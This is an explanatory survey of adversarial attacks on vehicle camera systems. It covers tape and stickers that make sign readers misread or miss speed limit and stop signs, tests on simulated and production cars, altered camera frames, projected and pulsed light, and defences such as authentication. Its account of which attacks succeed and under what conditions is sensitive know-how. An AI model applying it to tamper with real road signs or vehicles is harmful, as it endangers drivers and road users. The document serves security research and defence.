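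Many cars also warn a driver who exceeds the limit. If the camera reads 85 instead of 35, the warning never comes, and the driver loses a safety feature without noticing. If the camera reads a limit that is too low, the car gives false alarms. The driver can ignore these or switch the system off, but under the European rules the system turns back on the next time the car starts.

The regulation also allows carmakers to install a speed control function, which holds the car at or below the limit it has detected. This function can't make a car speed up, so a false reading of 85 would have no effect. A false reading of 30 km/h on a motorway would slow the car by at most 11 km/h per second, and the traffic behind would have to react. The driver can override the function by pressing the accelerator harder.

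Cruise control that adopts the detected limit is more dangerous, because it can accelerate the car. In the McAfee test, the driver had to turn it on first and could then brake. Collision avoidance might also have helped. Stumpf notes that the car ahead was the main influence on the Tesla's speed, so the tape couldn't have made it ram stopped traffic. These safeguards help least on an empty road with a sharp bend, where there is no car to follow. With the same braking force, a car needs twice the distance to stop from 50 mph as from 35 mph, and almost six times as much from 85 mph.

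Software could also compare the reading with a map. If the mapped limit is 35, that is a good reason to reject a reading of 85. But maps go out of date, and temporary limits at roadworks are supposed to differ from them. The European approval tests check that cars recognise these temporary signs, so the software can't always rely on the map. One compromise is to accept unexpectedly low limits more readily than unexpectedly high ones, though someone could then slow cars down with a false sign.

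A self-driving car has no driver to notice the mistake, so it has to correct it using maps, other sensors and the driving software. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead, but it can't read the number on a sign.

### Stop sign attacks in a simulated driving system

Researchers had tested most stop sign attacks by counting the video frames in which a detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether those misses would make a car run the stop sign.

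The researchers recreated five combinations of attack and detector. One used the method Eykholt and colleagues developed for YOLO v2. Its success rate over the last 30 feet was 61.0%, close to the original 63.5%. The researchers printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

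They then put these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the real printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and then to planning and control software based on existing driving systems. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line:

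$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the car passes the stop line}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

None of the five combinations produced a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs per speed. Yet the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, about 45% on average.

The main reason was that the car had to detect the sign before coming within its stopping distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected one altered sign in 90.4% of frames, compared with 100% for an unaltered sign.

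The highest miss rate, 71.2% for YOLO v2, also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either. By the same calculation from the study's figures, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added less than five percentage points.

The tracker also helped, because it drops a sign only after several misses in a row. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses six particular frames in a row is $0.6^6$, or about 5%. The chance that it misses 40 in a row is about one in 750 million. Real misses tend to cluster, since consecutive frames look alike. The simulation deleted detections at random, so it may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

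Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion. Earlier methods had given equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. But at constant speed, a car takes four times as long to go from 40 metres to 20 as from 10 to 5, although the sign's size in the image doubles both times. The new versions took this difference into account and focused on distances from which the car could still stop. The average violation rate rose to about 70%, and individual results ranged from 10% to 100%.

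This average covers only the combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the simulated car had no other safeguard, such as a map of stop signs, to prevent the violations.

The original result of zero also depended on the settings. When the researchers made the car brake more gently at 35 mph and used a tracker that dropped a sign after five or six missed frames, one of the unmodified attacks caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians, also without any redesign, caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. A high miss rate therefore doesn't establish that a car will break the law, but an attack that fails on one driving system may still work on another.

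### How often cars get ordinary limits wrong

The European requirement for speed assistance has covered all new cars since July 2024. It has no legal force in the United Kingdom, but Auto Express' *Speed limiters now required on all new cars* reports that manufacturers have shown no sign of leaving the system out of cars sold there.

To gain approval, a car must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three cars just over 4,500 miles and also checked whether each showed the right limit each time it changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results.

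| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a short error has little effect on accuracy measured by distance. If a car drives 100 miles, passes 20 speed limit changes and gets five of them wrong for a mile each, it is correct for 95% of the distance but only 75% of the changes.

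Some of these errors had causes other than misread signs, such as the Tesla's poor map data in the countryside. But the cars also displayed limits that don't exist in the United Kingdom, including 100 mph. Six years after the McAfee test, some production cars still lacked a basic check for impossible speeds. Thatcham warned that such a reading could cause harsh braking or acceleration if the system was linked to cruise control.

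Errors also lead drivers to switch the system off, which can lead to more speeding. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from a US road safety institute, cites studies in which speed assistance reduced speeding. Speed-related crashes killed 11,288 people in the United States in 2024, 29% of all road deaths.

The official tests mostly exclude altered signs. The European regulation sets its accuracy requirements for signs without significant damage, such as vandalism. The US draft specifies standard signs on a closed track, in daylight and good weather. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the system may behave unexpectedly if a sign is dirty, partly hidden or unusual. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, is introducing road tests of around 1,200 miles per car in at least three countries, according to Autocar's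 *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. These should include more worn and obscured signs, but they don't test deliberate attacks.

Cars already misread so many signs that a few altered ones would hardly change their overall accuracy. Altered signs are dangerous because an attacker can choose where the error happens and whether the car reads the limit as too high or too low. For example, the attacker could make the car read a much higher limit just before a bend. Manufacturers would remove much of this danger by making their cars safe against ordinary misreadings.

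### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, no crash or official investigation appears to have been publicly attributed to a deliberately altered road sign. The sign attacks described in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) are demonstrations by researchers. The survey also mentions two well-known crashes involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona, but doesn't attribute either to an attack.

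This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone could remove a piece of tape before investigators arrived, and police might blame the driver for speeding. Still, a vandal who wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as removing a stop sign, which also affects human drivers.

*Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (Claims Journal, 2020) reported that Povolny called it "quite improbable" that attackers would use such methods before truly autonomous vehicles arrived. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and people do interfere with them, but with cruder methods. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who blocked Waymo's taxis with his car, put traffic cones around them and threw eggs. The taxis stayed put because they correctly recognised the cones.

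## Sign attacks tested on four production cars

McAfee's tape fooled two Teslas with an older camera but not a car with a newer one, so the test gave little idea of how other cars would react. In a study presented at NDSS, a security conference, in early 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on the commercial sign readers in four recent cars. Nearly all the attempts failed. The researchers think this is partly because sign readers commonly store the signs they detect.

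### The cars and the altered signs

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To make it harder to match a result to a manufacturer, they listed five models, including one they hadn't tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 could read only stop signs, Car 2 could read stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 could read only speed limits, so the team had five sign-reading functions to attack. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs. In the United States, 25 mph signs usually stand near homes and schools.

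The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, because a sign recognition system is useless if it can't detect signs. It chose the three attacks that had already worked in physical tests on models they weren't designed for. These were Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on detectors, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues that had also fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model.

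None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked the original researchers for help. They checked their versions against the original results, using the same detectors and distances. Eykholt and colleagues' attack reached 60.5%, compared with 63.5% in the original, and Jia and colleagues' attack reached 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. The attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* reached 84.5%, well above the original 60.5%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain why the attacks failed on the cars.

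Since the cars' software is closed, the team computed every attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks and two surrogates gave six altered versions of each sign, or 30 combinations across the five target functions.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, and measured the light to keep conditions similar. For each run, they started about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to recognise even an unaltered one, and drove past it at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there. They made three runs per combination, too few for a precise success rate. They also made three runs with an unaltered sign for each function, and the cars recognised it every time. The signs stood on the roof only for the test, so the cars could not have relied on map data.

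Earlier studies had mostly counted video frames, but production cars don't usually show what they detect from frame to frame. A newly detected speed limit, for example, appeared on the display only when the car was halfway past the sign, where the new limit begins to apply. The team therefore counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the correct sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

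This measure covers the whole sign reader, including any checks and memory it has, but only up to what the car displays. The study doesn't establish whether an error would have made any of the cars brake or change speed.

### Two successes out of thirty

| Car and sign | Unaltered sign recognised | Altered versions that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 |
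| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |

Both successes were on Car 2's stop sign function. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack, computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, computed on YOLO v5. Each worked in all three runs, but neither worked when the team computed it on the other surrogate. The remaining 28 combinations failed in every run. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had fooled a commercial car in its original test, didn't work on any of these four cars.

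The overall success rate was 2 out of 30, or 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks had transferred to other models 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time, an average of 51.6%.

The two averages aren't directly comparable. The original papers generally measured success frame by frame, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the right sign at the right time. A car can miss a sign in half of the frames and still display it correctly. So part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% may come from the stricter measure rather than from the cars' detectors being harder to fool than the research models.

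The low average is also only partly reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need every combination to work. Of the two cars that could read stop signs, one was vulnerable, and two of the six altered stop signs worked on it every time. Car 2 was even easier to fool than the research models. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had transferred in only 18.9% of frames, but one of the rebuilt versions hid the stop sign from Car 2 throughout all three runs.

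The researchers could only guess why. The manufacturer may have set the detector to report a stop sign only at high confidence, to avoid false alarms. This would make signs easier to hide, just as a higher threshold lets more spam through a mail filter. Or the car may use an older type of detector, since new research takes years to reach production cars. The team also didn't test signs with randomly placed stickers, so Car 2, like McAfee's Teslas, may not have needed a computed pattern.

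Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. They divided the sales of the brands on their list by the largest possible number of such cars. But the list includes a brand they didn't test, and they assumed that one model represents every model its brand sells. That assumption is risky, because the attacks that worked on Car 2's stop sign function didn't work on the same car's speed limit function.

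UC Irvine's announcement (2025) made the findings sound more dramatic. The university said the researchers had shown that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, and that such attacks can make some vehicles detect signs that don't exist. But the researchers drove the cars themselves, at walking pace or a little faster, and tested only hiding attacks on them. Their results on false signs came from research detectors and a calculation. The lead researcher, Ningfei Wang, also told the university that anyone with common software, a graphics card and a colour printer could make the stickers. That may be true, but making stickers that work on a particular car is harder. Most of the researchers' own stickers failed, even though the original teams had advised them.

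### How long a car remembers a sign

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. To test this, they parked each car and showed it an unaltered sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been.

If the car had stored a stop sign, the display would keep showing it until the car passed the sign's location. A stored speed limit would appear as the car passed the sign's location. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved this way in every run, even when they had seen the sign for only one second a minute earlier, but Car 1 never did.

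Wang and colleagues use the term "spatial memorisation" to mean that the car stores a sign's type and location until it has passed the sign, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker, like the one in Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation, also keeps track of a sign between detections, but typically for no more than three seconds. Spatial memorisation is useful in normal driving. If a lorry blocks the view of a stop sign just before a junction, the driver should still see the warning.

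With this kind of memory, one correct detection is enough for the car to store a sign, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack only has to work once. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one half of the approach and always fails in the other, for an average success rate of 50%. A hiding attack would never work, because the car would detect and store the sign in the half where the attack fails, but an appearing attack would always work, because the car would store the false sign in the other half.

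### The arithmetic of hiding and appearing

The same reasoning applies when success is a matter of chance. Say the car has $m$ separate chances to detect and store a sign, and the attack fools it at each one with probability $x$. If the chances are independent, the probability that the attack works on the whole approach is

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

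To hide a sign, the attack must succeed $m$ times in a row, so the probabilities multiply. An appearing attack fails only if every attempt fails, which has probability $(1-x)^m$.

A sign is typically in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds, and the cars needed at most one second to store it, so a car has at least two to five chances to do so. The results below are for five chances.

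| Success at each chance | Hiding works | Appearing works | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% | 41.0 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% | 41.0 |
| 99% | 95.1% | Almost 100% | 4.9 |

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack both succeed half the time at each chance, the hiding attack works on about one approach in 32 and the appearing attack works on about 31 in 32.

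The difference is largest when $x$ is 0.5 and is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1. The car's memory doesn't help an attack that never works or hurt a hiding attack that always works. Wang and colleagues describe the difference as at least 50 percentage points with two chances and up to 93.8 with five. But with two chances the difference is $2x(1-x)$, which is at most 50 points. Differences this large therefore occur mainly with attacks of moderate strength.

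Real attacks work better at some distances than at others, so the researchers also needed a version that allows for this. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector normally starts to detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can store it. The car travels $vt$ metres during each chance, so there are $m = d/(vt)$ chances in total. If testers divide the approach into $n$ equal sections, each section contains $d/(nvt)$ of them. Writing $h_i$ and $a_i$ for the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks in section $i$, the two measures are

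$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

If the success rate is $x$ in every section, these become the simple formulas above.

Researchers can calculate these measures from the frame counts they already collect, without access to a production car. But they need to know $t$, and the experiment showed only that $t$ was at most one second for the cars that stored signs.

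### Earlier attacks recalculated

Wang and colleagues printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and calculated the ordinary frame average and the new measure. They averaged the new measure over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. They did this for the detector each attack was designed for and for six other research detectors.

| Hiding attack | Intended detector, frames | Intended detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, frames | Six other detectors, whole approach |
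|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The estimated success rates fall sharply, even though the attacker knows the intended detector completely. In the middle of the approach, between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, Jia and colleagues' attack fooled the detector in only 3.1% of frames, which gives a car with memory a good opportunity to store the sign. The attack had reached 98.7% when tested at its original distances, so its measured success depended heavily on the distances used.

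Eykholt and colleagues' attack worked in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Some of the long-range successes may not be due to the stickers, since YOLO v2 missed even unaltered signs at that range in Wang, Luo and colleagues' test. Such misses inflate the frame average but have little effect on the new measure, because multiplying by a success rate of 100% leaves the result unchanged. This makes the new measure better than the frame average, even apart from the question of memory.

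However, the new measure depends strongly on how long the car needs to store a sign. For Eykholt and colleagues' attack at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 2% if the car needs half a second and about 15% if it needs a full second. The published 6.6% is an average over many such assumptions, so it isn't a prediction for any particular car.

In the figures for the six other detectors, two of the attacks surprisingly seem to work better on detectors they weren't designed for. This is probably because some of the six were much easier to fool than others. An attack that almost always hid the sign from one detector and almost never from the other five would still have an average success rate of about 17%. An attacker would care less about this average than about which detector the car uses.

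Comparing the hiding and appearing attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* shows how the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion.

| Attack and detector | Frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, intended detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, intended detector | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, six other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, six other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Hiding a real sign is much harder than creating a false one by the new measure, although it looks easier by the frame average. Ningfei Wang told UC Irvine that the cars' memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected."

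The measure can also change how useful an improvement to an attack seems. *Seeing isn't Believing* introduced a design with one pattern for long distances and another for short distances. When Wang and colleagues added this to an appearing attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, the frame average rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the estimate for the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%. Even the simpler attack almost always fooled the detector at some point during the approach.

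### Are the chances really independent?

Successive views of a sign are similar, so if low sun or an unusual camera makes an attack work at 20 metres, the same condition will probably help at 15 metres too. The formulas don't account for this because they treat each chance as independent.

Suppose the light suits the attacker on half of all approaches, and the attack then succeeds at each chance with probability 0.9. On the other half, the probability is only 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but with five chances the hiding attack now works on

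$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^5 + 0.1^5) \approx 29.5\%$$

of approaches, instead of 3.1%. The appearing attack works on 70.5% instead of 96.9%. In the extreme case, where the first chance decides all the others, both attacks work exactly half the time and memory makes no difference.

When views are similar, hiding attacks therefore succeed more often than the formulas predict, and appearing attacks less often. But if two attacks have the same pattern of successes and failures, the hiding attack still can't do better than the appearing one, because it has to succeed every time and the appearing attack only has to succeed once. So the claim that memory favours false signs is better supported than the size of the advantage.

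Each pairing of the four cars with a pattern either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that the views were closely related. Whether an attack worked seems to have depended mostly on the car and pattern and little on chance, at least in steady afternoon light.

The low speed also gave the cars more chances to store a sign. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, but at 5 mph it takes 13.4 seconds and has six times as many chances. If a hiding attack succeeds 90% of the time at each chance and the car needs one second to store a sign, the formula gives a success rate of 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because a slow car sees nearly the same view many times. Still, the 6.67% may understate how well these attacks would hide signs from cars with memory at normal speeds. The low speed also makes the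 two successes on Car 2 more impressive, because the stickers had to keep working for longer.

### Memory doesn't explain everything

Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation "one potential major factor" behind the low success rate, but their results suggest it can't be the only one. Car 2 stores signs, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled. Car 1 doesn't store them, and none of the six altered stop signs fooled it. If memorisation were the main protection, the attacks should have fooled Car 1 rather than Car 2.

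The researchers' definition of success may explain some of this. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If even a brief display was enough, Car 1 also had many chances to defeat the attack, although it stored nothing.

A simpler explanation is that most of the altered signs never fooled the cars' detectors. The researchers designed them for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and the manufacturers may use different models. If the detector recognises the altered sign in every frame, it makes no difference whether the car has a memory.

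As further evidence for their explanation, the researchers note that the new measure averages 12.6% across the six other research detectors, fairly close to the 6.67% on the cars. But the two figures come from different conditions. The 12.6% is for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the formula would give a lower figure at 5 mph. The 6.67% also comes from a single vulnerable function, on Car 2, and would otherwise have been zero. To separate the effect of memory from that of the detectors, the researchers would have needed to see what each car detected from frame to frame, which isn't possible with closed systems.

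Memory more plausibly explains what could happen with false signs. Ma and colleagues, who later tested appearing attacks on two production cars, followed the same procedure of moving the car away from the test site after every run and making sure that the false sign was no longer in its memory. Otherwise, one success could have carried over to the next run and raised the success rate. Their 97% success rate is consistent with false signs being the easier attack, but it isn't cleanly comparable with the earlier 6.67% because both the cars and the method for generating the attack were different.

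Ma and colleagues also argue that memory could raise the success rate of their false stop sign to 100% even at night, when it fooled their detector in only 47.8% of frames. The formula gives about 96% for five independent chances, but the true figure could be much lower if the same night-time conditions affected every view. They didn't test the production cars at night, so their claim remains a prediction.

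In their driving simulation, the false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* never made the car stop, unlike their own. The car detected it only at short range, with too little time left to react. A late detection may be enough to put a false sign on the display, but it won't necessarily make the car brake, which suggests a limit to the rule that an appearing attack has to work only once. An attack that works from further away can therefore be more dangerous, even if the display-based measure barely changes.

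### Signs that the car misreads

The two formulas don't cover attacks like McAfee's tape, which make a car misread a sign instead of missing it. If such an attack works at some distances and fails at others, a car with memory has both a correct and a false reading of the same sign.

Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work at the greatest distance from which the car can read the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. For stop signs, the driver might see the correct and false signs in turn or both at once, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a success. They left these attacks for future work.

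### Disclosure and work since 2025

The researchers informed all four manufacturers of their results. Under their agreement with the companies, they don't reveal which car is which. This makes it harder for an attacker to pick a vulnerable model, but owners also can't find out whether their car is affected. The researchers don't report whether Car 2's manufacturer fixed the problem. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer cars.

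Other researchers have continued to separate errors in the model from their effect on the car. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which examines how pedestrians could work together to fool an autonomous car, compares how often the model detects a stop sign with how often it detects pedestrians. It counts an attack on the system as successful only if the car comes to a complete stop, which is a stricter test than looking at the display and closer to what other road users would notice. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, with the model's output controlling the vehicle.

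A car with memory stores a sign once it has detected it for long enough. To protect a real sign, a defence therefore only has to make it detectable once for that long, whereas a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on protecting real objects. Its program randomly generates slightly different versions of a detector for each frame and alters the image differently for each version. An attacker can't know in advance which versions the car will use, and a sticker that fools one may not fool the others. In the basic design, the program accepts an object if any of ten detectors finds it.

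Accepting any detection makes signs harder to hide but also lets through more false alarms, and a car with memory might store one of them. Wu and colleagues try to limit false alarms by looking at how much the detectors disagree, which they found helps distinguish a real object under attack from an ordinary false alarm. They don't address attacks that create false signs.

Running ten detectors is also slow. On the small computer Wu and colleagues used, one detector could process 66.9 frames per second but ten could process only 5.4, so a car at 30 mph would travel about 2.5 metres between frames instead of 20 centimetres. They developed a second version that normally runs one detector and switches on the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This saves computing power, but an attack that hides a sign from the start would not switch on the other detectors, because the sign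 would never have been tracked. Wu and colleagues tested their defence with printed patches and in a driving simulator, where the car could still stop safely at an altered stop sign. They did not test it on production cars.

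## Camera input changed by light or on its way to the model

A sticker affects every car that passes the sign, and investigators can find it afterwards. An attacker can avoid both problems by instead changing the light that reaches the camera or the image data that the camera sends to the model.

### Frames altered between the camera and the detector

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, altered images as they passed from a USB camera to an object detector. Unlike printed alterations, these change the pixel values directly, so they don't have to work across different distances and angles.

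An attacker has to reach the connection inside the device, and the researchers also needed full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLO, to compute the changes. They didn't have to break into the computer's operating system, which they consider much better protected than the sensors. They warn that a manufacturer could build such alterations into the camera itself.

The researchers tried to make the detector report objects that weren't there. They used a drive through one map in a driving simulator to compute a universal perturbation, which is one fixed set of pixel changes that works on many different images. They then tested it on 30-second videos from that map and six others, with different weather and times of day. The detector reported an average of 346 objects per image on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others. With an earlier attack method and the same limit on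 pixel changes, it reported no more than about three on any map.

Wu and colleagues didn't test a vehicle or connect the detector to driving software. A car that detects 346 objects might brake, or its software might reject the image as faulty. An attacker who controls the connection between the camera and the detector could also hide real obstacles without an adversarial example or any knowledge of the detector, by replacing the images with a recording of an empty road.

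The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), which compares the objects the detector reports with the real ones. Wu and colleagues consider mAP misleading for attacks. On a street with three cars, one attack might make the detector report nothing, while another might make it report 300 false objects and miss the three cars. Both attacks give an mAP of zero, but the first might make a vehicle drive on and the second might make it brake.

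Unlike an attack success rate, mAP also includes errors the detector would have made anyway. The researchers therefore counted the objects the detector reported, measured how much its confidence changed, and calculated what share of those objects it had also reported before the attack. On the six new maps, this share ranged from 0.3% to 11.2%.

That last measure can mislead too. If a detector still finds all three real cars but adds 97 false objects, only 3% of its output is unchanged. A tester who wants to know whether the attack hides real objects has to count the real objects separately.

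### What authentication can prove

The MIPI Camera Security Framework protects camera data in cars against this kind of interference. As *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains, it adds message authentication codes to the data stream. In simplified form, the sensor computes a code $t$ from the image $x$, a counter $c$ and a secret key $k$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c, x).$$

The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If an attacker has changed even one pixel, the codes don't match, and the attacker can't compute a valid code without the key. The counter guards against replay, in which an attacker sends an old image with its valid code. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026), a design for small devices, includes a similar check and lets the processor use a measurement only if it is authentic and fresh.

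Authentication would have exposed the altered frames in Wu and colleagues' test, but it protects the data only after the sensor computes the authentication code. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) points out that the wiring inside a device can remain exposed even when its external connections are encrypted, and proposes encrypting the signal in each pixel. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs the sensor as it reads out an image, leaving noisy dots or coloured strips. If the sensor computes the code after readout, the damaged image gets a valid code.

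A camera that its own manufacturer has tampered with would also pass the check, because it has a genuine key. No code can detect stickers or a misleading pattern of light on the sign itself.

### Light projected onto a stop sign

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) used an office projector to keep four models from recognising a real stop sign. The models were the detectors YOLO v3 and Mask R-CNN and the two sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had built for their sticker tests. The team placed the projector two metres from the sign and filmed with a phone from up to 12 metres away.

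A projector can add light to a sign but can't remove any, so it can't turn a white letter black as a sticker can. The pattern also fades as the surroundings get brighter. The projector cast up to about 800 lux (a unit of how much light falls on a surface) onto the sign. That could make parts of the sign almost eight times as bright in surroundings of 120 lux, but only 2.3 times as bright at 600 lux. On a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux, it would make them only around 4% brighter.

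The researchers measured how colours from the projector looked on the sign, then searched for a pattern that worked across many simulated distances, angles and backgrounds. The table shows how often each model failed to recognise the sign indoors when the projected pattern was designed for that model.

| Model | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
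| GTSRB-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| LISA-CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |

Without the projection, all four models recognised the sign reliably, apart from a few misses by LISA-CNN. Mask R-CNN was the hardest to fool, perhaps because it sometimes recognised stop signs from their outline alone. But it took up to 14 times as long as YOLO v3 to process an image, which is a serious disadvantage in a car.

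Patterns designed for the two detectors also hid the sign from Google's commercial image recognition service in every tested frame at 120 lux, but in only 17% to 24% of frames at 600 lux.

For a road test, the researchers drove towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h, with a phone filming from inside the car. The light level was again about 120 lux. They fed the video to their four models. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The researchers didn't test the car's own sign reader or whether an automated vehicle would have failed to stop.

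Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack is practical mainly near sunrise or sunset or on dark, overcast days. Other light attacks don't need darkness. In one that Gupta and Passerone describe, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier labelled it as 80 km/h. Another used LEDs with changing light, which created stripes in the camera image because many cameras record an image row by row. People couldn't see the stripes.

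The Oxford team also tried three defences on the two classifiers. One program looked for a small area that strongly influenced the result, as a sticker might. The projected pattern covered the whole sign, and the program missed it in at least 93% of the test images. Another defence, randomly resizing the images, made the attack more successful in some conditions. At 600 lux, it raised the attack's success rate on GTSRB-CNN from 13% to 51%, apparently because the classifier already had trouble with resized images.

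Training the classifiers on adversarial examples worked much better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20% for GTSRB-CNN and to less than 0.1% for LISA-CNN, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.4 percentage points. But the researchers didn't design new projections for the retrained classifiers, so an attack tailored to them might do better.

### Flashes between exposures

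Pulsed light can disturb the image without projecting a pattern onto an object. Many cameras take several exposures of the same scene in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The method assumes the lighting stays the same across exposures.

Under steady light, an exposure four times as long as another records four times as much light from the same spot, for example 40 units instead of 10. If a flash adds 100 units to the long exposure only, the values become 140 and 10, which steady light could not produce. The merged image may then be too bright, too dark or too low in contrast, depending on how the camera combines the exposures.

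In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dim room, each two metres from a pulsing light. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under continuous light of the same measured brightness. Most of the other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in parts of the scene.

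The darkening may have been less dramatic than it sounds, because the comparison was with a brightly lit scene. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under continuous light and 9.0 under pulsed light. The scene with no added light was therefore also more than 80% darker than the one under continuous light. Still, the pulsed light made the image slightly darker than it was with no added light, although it added a lot of light to the scene. Ordinary glare wouldn't explain that.

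One of the seven cameras didn't merge exposures, yet 27% of its frames were at least 50% darker under pulsed light than under continuous light. Only 1% were at least 80% darker. Merging exposures therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

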